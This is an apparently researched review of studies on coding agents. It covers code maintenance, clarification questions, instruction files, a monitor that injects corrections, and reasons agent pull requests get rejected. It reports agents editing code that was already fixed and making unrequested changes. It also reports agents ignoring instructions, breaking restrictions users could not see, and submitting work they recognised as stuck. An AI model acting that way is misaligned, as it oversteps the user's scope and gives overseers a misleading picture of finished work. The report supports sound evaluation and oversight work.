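The choice of models may also matter. Patel and colleagues used older models, and the drop they found ranged from almost nothing for GPT-5 to 9 points for GLM 4.7. Half of the combinations in SWE-Maintain used a GPT model. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

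The two studies' results may be partly compatible. On the new task's tests, SWE-Maintain estimates a change of −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, which includes CodeThread's 3-point drop on SWE-bench Verified. For passing all tests, though, SWE-Maintain rules out a drop of more than half a point. CodeThread's overall gap is based on about 2,560 pairs and SWE-Maintain's finding of no drop on 619, and both studies ran each attempt only once.

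Both comparisons also favour the developers' code because later tests and changes were written to fit it, which has little to do with its quality. In SWE-Maintain, Claude Code had to make `crontab`, a scheduling library, work under Python 3. The developer defined a substitute for a missing Python 2 function once for the whole file, while the agent replaced only the calls that the task required. The agent's code passed the tests for the first two tasks. By the third, the file contained new code that relied on the developer's substitute, and eight of ten tests failed. This is an example of code debt, although the study found none overall. But if the project had used the agent's version, the developers would have written the later code differently. In CodeThread, the agent also worked from a description that might have left out how the original code handled an unusual input.

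Neither study found that complicated code was the problem, and a third experiment supports them. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made cleaner and messier versions of six projects that behaved the same, and gave Claude Code 33 tasks on each. It passed 91.3% of the tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it used about 7% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding messy code, so finding no difference in correctness went against their employer's interest. Messy structure makes somewhat more work for an agent, but it doesn't explain why agents fail more often on code that other agents wrote.

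The two studies may both be right about their own tasks, because passing earlier tests may be enough only when the tests cover the behaviour that later work depends on. To check this, researchers could write tests for the error handling in CodeThread's human versions and drop every agent version that fails them. If that closed the gap, untested behaviour would be its main cause.

### When an agent should stop

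SWE-Maintain supports a stricter stopping rule than the model's own judgment. Before an agent stops, it should run the tests of all earlier tasks and repair whatever its change has broken. Pan and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Their agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so an agent in a real project with good tests should inherit fewer failures than the 68% suggests. If a test already fails when the agent starts, the agent should repair or report it before building on the faulty code. If an agent produces no valid change, the harness shouldn't treat the task as finished and start the next one.

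CodeThread implies that passing tests is not enough reason to stop. Suppose an agent rewrites `refunds_owed` to make it faster and also makes it return 0 on database errors. Every test with a working database passes. The next task is to put sellers on the `pay_later` list when the database is unavailable. The code for that task relies on an exception that `refunds_owed` no longer raises, so the list stays empty and the marketplace overpays.

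Before stopping, the agent could search its diff for checks, fallbacks and exceptions that change the code's earlier behaviour, and restore that behaviour unless the task requires the change. The agents in CodeThread couldn't do this because the original functions were gone, but in an ordinary repository they are still in the Git history. If other code depends on the failure, a test that makes the database query fail would also protect that behaviour from the next agent's changes. If continuous integration already runs all the tests, the agent can wait for the result instead of running them again itself.

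### People who maintain agents' code

In both studies, the researchers compared success only on later work done by agents. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because including them would have meant recruiting many developers. Yet people still do most of the maintenance on files that agents created, and agents do only about 17%, according to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026). These files also get fewer and smaller changes than files created by people, but that may be because developers avoid code they find hard to understand.

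The best experiment with human maintainers predates coding agents. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI. Whether the original developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long they took or to the quality of their code. The experiment had 151 participants, almost all professionals, but it took place in late 2024, when a person still chose and placed most of the code.

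People may also struggle with code that an agent wrote for them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their game using only the chatbot. Although the agent group began with better programs, they did little better than the chatbot group at extending them.

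## Wrong assumptions and unasked questions

On 26 January 2026, Karpathy posted notes on X about working with coding agents. In a passage that a commenter quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by bigwheels (2026), Karpathy wrote that agents no longer made simple syntax errors, and that their most common mistake was to "make wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them". They also didn't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or object when they should. Karpathy had not been able to fix this with a few instructions in CLAUDE.md, but still considered agents a huge improvement overall.

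Some of these assumptions are about what the user wants. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the request is to "organize" a list. One model asks whether this means sorting, and in which order. A weaker model writes code that sorts the list by ID in ascending order. That code may run without errors, but only the user can tell whether it does what they meant.

Other assumptions are about how code behaves. Suppose an agent calculates the marketplace's 5% seller fee with `round(price / 20)` and assumes that Python rounds halves up. The exact fee on a 50p item is 2.5 pence, but Python returns 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. The agent can check this by running one line of code, without asking anyone.

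An agent may also assume that a change is needed when it isn't. For example, a seller reports a wrong price label, and someone fixes it that afternoon. The next morning, an agent receives the old report and changes code that already works.

### Repairing code that already works

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested how agents respond to reports of bugs that have already been fixed. They took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' correct fix to each project, and gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program alone, although agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. In the standard setup, the project was ready to run and the fix was its latest commit.

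Agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex did best, while Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3.5-122B did worse. More reasoning made little difference, but the wording of the request mattered a lot. The table shows how often two models changed code that was already correct.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
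|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the task | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Reproducing a bug means making it happen again, which shows that it still exists. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only if they also had permission to stop. With either of the last two instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was gone, according to a model that labelled the records. Without permission to stop, it often edited the code anyway. The permission didn't make either model worse at fixing real bugs.

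Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. In Ye and colleagues' training procedure, for example, a feature is always missing, so an attempt that changes nothing always fails. The explanation is plausible, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't train a model to test it.

However, permission to stop also made agents more likely to leave broken code unchanged. In 150 tasks, the researchers replaced the correct fix with a failed attempt by a weak model, so the code still needed repair. With the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to stop, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

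Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone about as often when the earlier fix was wrong (70.7%) as when it was right (65.0%). The tasks with a wrong fix were harder than average, but the failed fix clearly lowered Sonnet 4.6's success rate on them, from 27.3% with no earlier attempt to 8.7%. Agents may be too quick to accept a change that looks like a fix.

### Success with guesses, questions and full information

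If an assumption is about what the user wants, the agent may have to ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much asking helps. They based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and can question a language model that plays the client and has the full requirements. It then builds the software without further contact. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every test.

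Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied obstacles that an agent discovers only as it works. Half of their 300 tasks are software changes and half are database queries, and each task contains three to five obstacles. An obstacle may be a missing value, a vague term or a contradiction, for example when one requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another denies it.

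In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks that agents could solve when given the full text. The results below are for tasks that involve using software tools, not programming.

| Study, tasks and model | Cannot ask | May ask | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software, GPT-5.4 | near 0% | 1.3% | 67.3% |
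| Trinh and colleagues, software, Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Pu and colleagues, one detail missing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Pu and colleagues, two details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.7% | 80.6% | 100% |

In the last two studies, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

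The first column doesn't show how often guesses fail in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. In SWE-Clar, the missing information includes the exact form of the program's input and output, which the tests require but a real client might not care about. Pu and colleagues used tasks whose missing information was easier to guess, but they too chose the mix of easy and hard gaps.

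In every row, letting agents ask questions recovered only part of the performance lost to missing information. The agents in SWE-Clar had instructions to ask, so reluctance can't be the whole reason. They stopped too early or asked about the wrong things. By the end of the questioning, the client had fully revealed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks.

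In HiL-Bench, agents had to notice the gaps themselves. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about more of the obstacles than GPT-5.4 did (34.6% compared with 27.0%), but a smaller share of its questions were relevant (26.3% compared with 52.3%). The GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. Opus 4.6 more often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

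An agent can understand what the client wants and still write code that doesn't do it. In one SWE-Clar task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should raise an error. But its program first converted the input to a list, and Luna overlooked that this turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so no error occurred.

An earlier paper, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), also found that models rarely asked questions unless the prompt required them to. It shortened the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and let agents question a simulated user who had the originals. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing even when the prompt called questions critical to success.

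Some gaps in instructions barely affect whether an agent completes the task, which makes them easy to miss. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of 48 tasks and ran them 20,160 times with 20 combinations of model and harness. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear or missing, such as a ban on reading certain files, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

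An agent can't knowingly follow a rule that nobody has told it, so some of these violations were unavoidable. But a user who looked only at the finished work wouldn't see the violations. Huang and colleagues also estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have let them complete unfinished tasks but prevented few of the violations.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asks about everything is also a poor assistant. Pu and colleagues list three costs of a question: it breaks the user's concentration, holds up the work and, if it happens too often, erodes trust. A simple rule weighs these costs against the risk of guessing. The agent should ask if:

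chance of a wrong guess × cost of rework > cost of the interruption

Suppose an interruption takes ten minutes of the user's time, and it's unclear whether sellers' prices already include tax. The agent estimates that its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would mean three hours of rework. The expected rework from guessing is 0.3 × 180 = 54 minutes, so the agent should ask. It's also unclear how to order the sellers on an internal page. This guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, but changing the order takes four minutes, so the expected rework is only two minutes and the agent should just choose.

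The agent is less sure about the order of the sellers than about the tax, but only the tax question is worth asking. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than the cost of the interruption divided by the cost of rework. For the tax question, that threshold is 10/180, or about 6%, so even an agent that was 90% sure should ask.

People seem to decide whether to ask a question in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the decision by how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In two experiments, people tended to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

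Rework can involve more than programming. If the marketplace overcharges buyers for a week, someone has to refund them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run commands on live servers, where the stakes are also high. But a question is worthless if every possible answer leads to the same program, so *CONTRA* (2026) tries to select only questions whose answers would change what the program does. Asking the user to reconfirm a settled decision is nearly worthless too, and ParanoiaEval counts it as a violation.

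The longer an agent builds on a wrong guess, the more work it usually has to redo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points in their work. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in 78% of cases when they got the information after 10% of the work, and in 50% when they got it after 30%. After 70%, they succeeded in 39%, no better than the 40% they achieved without it. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. These figures come from small sets of tasks, but they are consistent with late corrections requiring more rework.

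When the agents could choose when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Three older models each worked through 100 sessions on seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23% of its sessions, with the first coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

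The rule's weakness is that the agent has to estimate its own chance of guessing wrong. An agent that is confidently wrong will put that chance near zero and never ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that makes the model rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and requires it to ask a question if the rating is above a set threshold. This at least makes the model consider whether the request is unclear. But a fixed threshold ignores how much rework a wrong guess would cause, so the same threshold applies to choosing a button's colour and deleting a database.

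Training may improve the estimates. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed an obstacle, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of obstacles found. Leaving the final reward aside, the average reward for a question is positive when its chance of being relevant is above 25%. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

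### Plans, approval and quick experiments

Karpathy found that agents did better in plan mode, a setting in which the agent reads the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything. A plan is most useful for catching wrong guesses if it lists the agent's assumptions and what supports each one:

```text
Task: let sellers set a price for each item

Plan
1. Add a price field to the listing form and store the price in pence.
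2. Show the new price on the item page and at the checkout.

Assumptions
- The seller's price does not include tax. Nothing in the project settles this.
- Items without a price keep the standard one. Nothing in the project settles this.
- All prices are in pounds. The checkout accepts no other currency.
```

The user can correct the assumption about tax in a few seconds, before any code depends on it. Grouping assumptions also makes smaller ones worth checking. If three guesses would each waste four minutes on average, none of them justifies a ten-minute interruption on its own, but together they would waste 12 minutes, and the user can settle all three at once.

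Some evidence supports settling questions before coding. When Li and colleagues let two models alternate between asking questions and coding, instead of asking everything first, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. In SlopCodeBench, the plan-first prompt made code less eroded but didn't raise the share of checkpoints that passed all tests. Nobody approved a plan in either experiment, so the results don't show whether approval helps.

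The agent should still read the project before it asks. In HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the obstacles in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. Reading first also avoids needless questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

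An agent can usually test an assumption about how code behaves more quickly than it can ask the user about it. Running `round(50 / 20)` takes a second. If Luna had tested its program with an empty dictionary, it would have seen that no error occurred. Before fixing a reported bug, the agent can write a test that reproduces it, and the user should make clear that "already fixed" is an acceptable result. The test should cover everything in the report, not just its first example, because agents have accepted failed fixes as complete. The agent can also turn an answer from the user into a test.

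When a guess is easy to reverse, the agent can act on it and mention it in its final message, so the user knows what to change if the guess is wrong.

A plan can also let the user catch steps that would break restrictions the agent doesn't know about. If one step is to copy last month's orders from the live database for testing, the user can object before the agent touches any customer's data. An agent that asks only about gaps it has noticed wouldn't ask whether it may copy the orders.

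## Written instructions for coding agents and what they change

Karpathy added a few lines to CLAUDE.md to stop agents from making wrong assumptions, but the agents still made them. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless recommend written instructions against needless checks, overbuilt designs and unrequested changes, and both publish sample wording. In controlled studies, instruction files changed how agents worked but had no detectable effect on how many tasks they completed. The studies didn't measure how much needless code the agents wrote.

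### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic warns in its general prompting guide that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. The guide's sample instructions include this rule: "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." Under this rule, the agent should trust the project's own code and check data only where it arrives from users or outside services.

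This is the trust-boundary rule in one line, but the agent still has to work out what can't happen, which is the hard part. An agent that hasn't seen why a price is never missing will treat a missing price as possible, and can add a check for it without breaking the rule.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats the rule for work at higher effort settings. It also advises against compatibility layers where the agent could just change the code. Neither guide gives figures for the rule's effect. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that a longer instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions and committed test code, with no measurable change in task success, but gives no numbers. Under that instruction, the agent reports existing bugs instead of fixing them, unless the requested feature depends on the fix. If a request is ambiguous, the agent chooses the best-supported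 reading, states its assumption and builds only for that reading. In the marketplace, if a request didn't specify whether prices include tax, the agent wouldn't write code that accepts both kinds.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older coding model, includes a full prompt for a coding agent. The prompt's rule for errors begins "No broad catches or silent defaults" and forbids "success-shaped fallbacks". The 0 that `refunds_owed` returns when its query fails is one such fallback. OpenAI tuned the prompt on internal evaluations but doesn't report the effect of this rule.

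The same prompt encourages guessing by telling the agent to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and not to end with questions unless it is truly blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that it may be desirable for the agent to ask for clarification more often in actual use. A programmer who copies the whole prompt to get rid of silent fallbacks may also get an agent that guesses, for example, whether prices include tax.

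Newer models need different corrections. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and it may test small changes too broadly. OpenAI suggests telling it to run the required checks, then test further only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it.

Programmers can also write rules about patterns that are visible in the code:

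- Pass errors to the caller instead of logging a warning and continuing.
- If data should always exist, assume that it does.
- Don't use `getattr` or `hasattr` on fields that should always exist.
- Never return an invalid default value after an error.

In Python, `getattr(order, "price", 0)` is a short fallback that returns 0 if the order has no price field. An agent can recognise this pattern without understanding the whole program. Developers can also have the agent reread its changes before it finishes and replace any placeholder value with a descriptive error, since a model that breaks a rule while writing may still notice the violation afterwards.

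### How an instruction file reaches the model

OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends AGENTS.md for guidance that should last beyond one session. The harness copies the file's text into the prompt. Codex collects AGENTS.md files from the user's settings folder and from each folder between the top of the repository and the current directory. It adds each file as a separate message before the user's request, with the one from the most specific folder last, so a rule for a payments folder overrides a general one.

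Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md in much the same way. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reads the file when a session starts and places it directly after the system prompt, which contains the tool's own standing instructions. It loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. The model receives these rules as text, like the rest of the conversation, and nothing enforces them the way a linter enforces its rules.

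After a few hours of work, a few hundred words of instructions may be followed by hundreds of thousands of words of code and test output. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that performance declines as the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) fills up. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of the window than near the start. Anthropic describes Opus 5's instruction following as consistent throughout its million-token window, so early instructions may lose less of their effect with newer models.

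Instructions can also disappear altogether when a conversation becomes too long and the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a summary. The summary may omit a rule that the user typed halfway through the session. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Claude Code reinserts the top-level CLAUDE.md after compaction, but restores a subfolder's file only when the agent next reads a file that triggers it. Lasting rules are therefore safest in the top-level file. For harnesses that write their own summaries, Anthropic recommends asking the model to preserve every constraint and decision exactly.

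In SlopCodeBench, the code deteriorated even though every checkpoint started a new session with the quality instructions in the prompt. The fading of instructions within a session therefore can't be the only reason that agents neglect them.

### Effects on success, cost and behaviour

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions: no instruction file, a file generated by the agent's own setup command, and a file from the project's developers. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no developer-provided file, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that have one. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using four models in total, attempted each task once per condition. The table shows average changes compared with having no file, except for the last cost figure, which is a maximum.

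| Instruction file | Tasks | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +2.45 | +20% |
| Generated | Less popular projects | −2% | +3.92 | +23% |
| Written by developers | Less popular projects | +2.4% | +3.34 | at most +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Files generated by stronger models were not consistently better, and a file's length made no significant difference.

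The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. With a file, they ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. For example, agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Part of that difference probably comes from projects that don't use `uv`, since their files don't mention it.

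Overviews of the repository were less useful and didn't help agents reach the relevant files any sooner. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks from three projects, with three attempts per condition. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without the instruction file and 55.6% with it. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents made design or programming mistakes that the file wouldn't have prevented.

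This study is too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's own calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point difference, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

An instruction file can also save time. Khatri cites earlier work by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with AGENTS.md files finished sooner and produced fewer output tokens. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt was about 10 minutes shorter. Codex's running time didn't change. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of five tasks at most.

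Both studies judged success by tests, which code with a needless null check or an unnecessary class would usually pass. Their results therefore don't show that rules against such code are useless. A team could evaluate its own rules by counting broad exception handlers or unrequested files in the agent's changes, with and without the rules.

### A ban, a principle or a fact

The same instruction can take several forms. Suppose an agent has written this function for the marketplace:

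```python
def order_total(order):
    if order.price is None:
        return 0
    total = order.price + order.delivery
    if order.voucher is not None:
        total -= order.voucher.amount
    return total
```

An earlier function, `parse_order`, rejects any order without a price, so the price check is unnecessary. The voucher check is needed because most buyers have no voucher.

The ban "add no null checks" applies to both. If the agent obeys it, the program crashes whenever a buyer has no voucher. The agent might instead write `getattr(order.voucher, "amount", 0)`, which contains no null check but still handles a missing voucher. If someone later renames `amount`, every buyer with a voucher loses the discount and no error occurs.

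The principle "fail early" is safer. With it, the agent should replace `return 0` with an exception, which removes the most harmful part of the code. But the agent may keep a needless price check that now raises an error, because it can't tell from the principle whether a price can be missing. It could even treat a missing voucher as an error.

A fact can settle both questions: "`order_total` receives only orders that `parse_order` has validated. The price is always present, but the voucher may be None." But the fact can become outdated. If someone adds an import that bypasses `parse_order`, the price check becomes necessary, but agents that rely on the file will leave it out. A type such as `Price` is more reliable, because the type checker reports the mismatch. OpenAI strongly recommends reviewing AGENTS.md and similar files for GPT-6 Astra, which is more sensitive to them than earlier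 models.

The evidence on bans is mixed. In the over-editing study, a request to keep the original code made repairs smaller without lowering the pass rate. SlopCodeBench tested an anti-slop prompt that listed needless defensive checks among the faults to minimise. The resulting code was cleaner but scored lower on core tests. Neither study tested a flat ban on null checks.

The nearest evidence on principles is a change Anthropic made to Claude Code. The old system prompt instructed the agent to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for complex code that needs a longer explanation, and it could conflict with users' own instructions. The new prompt instructs the agent to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

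This change was part of a larger revision in which Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The result suggests that newer models don't need many of the old rules. It doesn't show that the principle works better than the ban, because Anthropic changed many other instructions too. In a project full of needless checks, the new wording could also lead agents to add more, because code that matches its surroundings would contain them too.

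Facts have been tested most directly, in ParanoiaEval. Limits and user decisions stated in the request had a large effect, and facts that ruled out a failure had a smaller one. But ParanoiaEval deleted the instruction files, so it doesn't show how well an agent would use the same facts if they were in AGENTS.md.

None of these experiments compared all three forms of one instruction. A programmer can also combine them, since according to Anthropic, a rule works better with its reason. In Anthropic's example, a prompt bans ellipses and explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then apply the reason to other cases. For `order_total`, the combination might be "`parse_order` guarantees a price, so don't check for one again", which doesn't affect the voucher check.

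### Corrections during a run

Whoever writes an instruction file has to predict where agents will go wrong, while a correction during the run can address the actual mistake. GPT-6 can accept a correction mid-run and keep the work it has already completed. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and few people want to watch an agent for hours.

Meta built a system that monitors coding agents. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) first had a language model classify about 43,000 records of Meta's engineers using a coding agent. It found misbehaviour in 29% of them. In 16% the agent didn't follow instructions, in 14% it repeatedly used tools incorrectly, in 6.6% it made unrequested changes, and in 5.2% it got stuck in a loop. A newer model reduced only some of these problems. With Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.5, unrequested changes fell from 6.6% to 5.2%, but loops rose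 from 2.2% to 3.6%.

While the agent works, Wink regularly sends the record so far to a second model. If that model finds misbehaviour, it writes a correction, which the harness adds to the conversation after the agent's next action without showing it to the user. In one case, an engineer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began to collect and read the changes itself. After the correction, it used the tool and completed the review.

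In 5,194 runs with a single correction, a model read the 15 steps after the correction and judged that the agent had recovered in 90.9% of them. The rate was 87.8% when the agent had ignored instructions or made unrequested changes. The system is probably less effective than these figures suggest. Runs in which the problem returned were more likely to need a second correction, and those that did were counted in a separate group, where the recovery rate was about 80%. A small manual check also found that about one in seven of the runs the model had marked as recovered had not. Some agents might also have recovered without a correction.

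Better evidence comes from a live comparison in which Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for only half of the traffic for 15 days. With Wink on, agents had significantly fewer failed tool calls and used fewer tokens per session, and engineers had to intervene less often.

Wink doesn't specifically target needless checks or poor design, so its effect on them is unknown. Corrections for these problems should probably be specific, since the agents tested by Chapados and colleagues responded far better to messages that named a function than to general reminders. For the faulty refund code, "handle errors properly" would be a poor correction, because the agent could conclude that the code already does. A better one is "`refunds_owed` returns 0 when the query fails, so `pay_seller` overpays. Let the exception through."

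### A short instruction file

This file for the marketplace applies these findings:

```text
- parse_order validates every order, so code in payments/ can rely on
  the price and the delivery fee. The voucher may be None.
- Check outside data where it enters the program: forms, imports and
  replies from other services.
- Catch an exception only where the program can recover from it. Never
  return 0 or an empty list in place of a failed result.
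- Keep as much of the existing code as the task allows. Report other
  problems instead of fixing them.
- Reproduce a reported bug first. If it no longer occurs, report that
  and change nothing.
- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. For a change in payments/,
  running tests/payments is enough.
- Ask before coding if different answers would lead to very different
  work. Otherwise choose one and state it in the final message.
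```

Nobody has tested the instruction file as a whole, and most of the experiments it is based on put the instruction in the request instead of a file.

| Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which values may be missing | Untested in this form. In ParanoiaEval, facts that ruled out a failure reduced precautions somewhat. |
| Check data where it enters | Untested on its own. Anthropic recommends it. |
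| No invented results after a failure | Untested on its own. OpenAI uses a similar rule. |
| Keep existing code and report other problems | Such requests made repairs to single functions smaller but did little in whole projects. Anthropic reports fewer unrequested additions with a similar scope rule. |
| Reproduce the bug first | In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, this reduced needless edits, but agents also left more failed fixes in place. |
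| Which tests are enough | In ParanoiaEval, stated limits reduced precautions sharply. Khatri found weaker evidence for the warning about slow tests. |
| When to ask | Untested in this form. Agents in *Ambig-SWE* rarely asked questions unless the prompt required them. |

The file leaves out an overview of the repository, because having one did not help agents find the relevant files sooner. It also leaves out a limit on complexity, because a linter can measure complexity and enforce the limit.

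## Reviewing agent-written changes

An instruction file won't prevent every needless check or misplaced function, so someone has to look for the rest before the change is merged, usually while reviewing the pull request. Several studies from 2026 used public GitHub reviews to find out what is wrong with agents' changes, but most of the rejected pull requests contained little criticism of the code.

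### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests by five coding agents and recorded the main reason for each rejection.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human involvement | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
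| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Incorrect or incomplete code was the reason in only 34 cases. No category covers needless checks or poor design, although the "unwanted feature" group includes complaints about excessive changes. One reviewer wrote "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pull requests.

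*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) compared 545 rejected pull requests by agents with 109 by people. In 67.9% of both groups combined, nobody had explained the rejection. Poor design was the reason for rejecting five of the agents' pull requests and six of the people's. Among pull requests with an explanation or at least some comments, that is 3% for agents and 15% for people.

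A reviewer may explain a design fault to a colleague, who can learn from it, but close an agent's pull request without comment, so the recorded reasons for failure do not show that agents produce better designs. The numbers are also very small. Nakashima and colleagues found seven reasons that occurred only for agents, including excessive size, but they examined five times as many pull requests by agents as by people. Eight of the agents' pull requests failed because of their size. At the same rate, one or two of the people's would have too, so finding none could be chance.

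Needless checks may be rare in these explanations because reviewers don't recognise them. The developers in ParanoiaEval disliked needless precautions, but they had been told which fact made each one needless.

### What a rejection count measures

Many rejections have nothing to do with the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) studied 306 rejected bug fixes by four agents and found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Another 53 pull requests closed automatically after inactivity, and in 26 the agent's service had failed or reached a usage limit. Only 17 fixes were rejected as incorrect.

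Such cases can distort comparisons between agents. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, collected 9,799 closed pull requests that people had reviewed. Projects had rejected 46% of those by the agent Devin and 29% of those by Codex, so Devin looks much worse. But when the researchers inspected a sample of 353 rejections, they found a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests, in 24% of Devin's and 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all pull requests that ended in a clear failure:

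- Devin: 0.46 × 0.24 ≈ 11%
- Codex: 0.29 × 0.48 ≈ 14%

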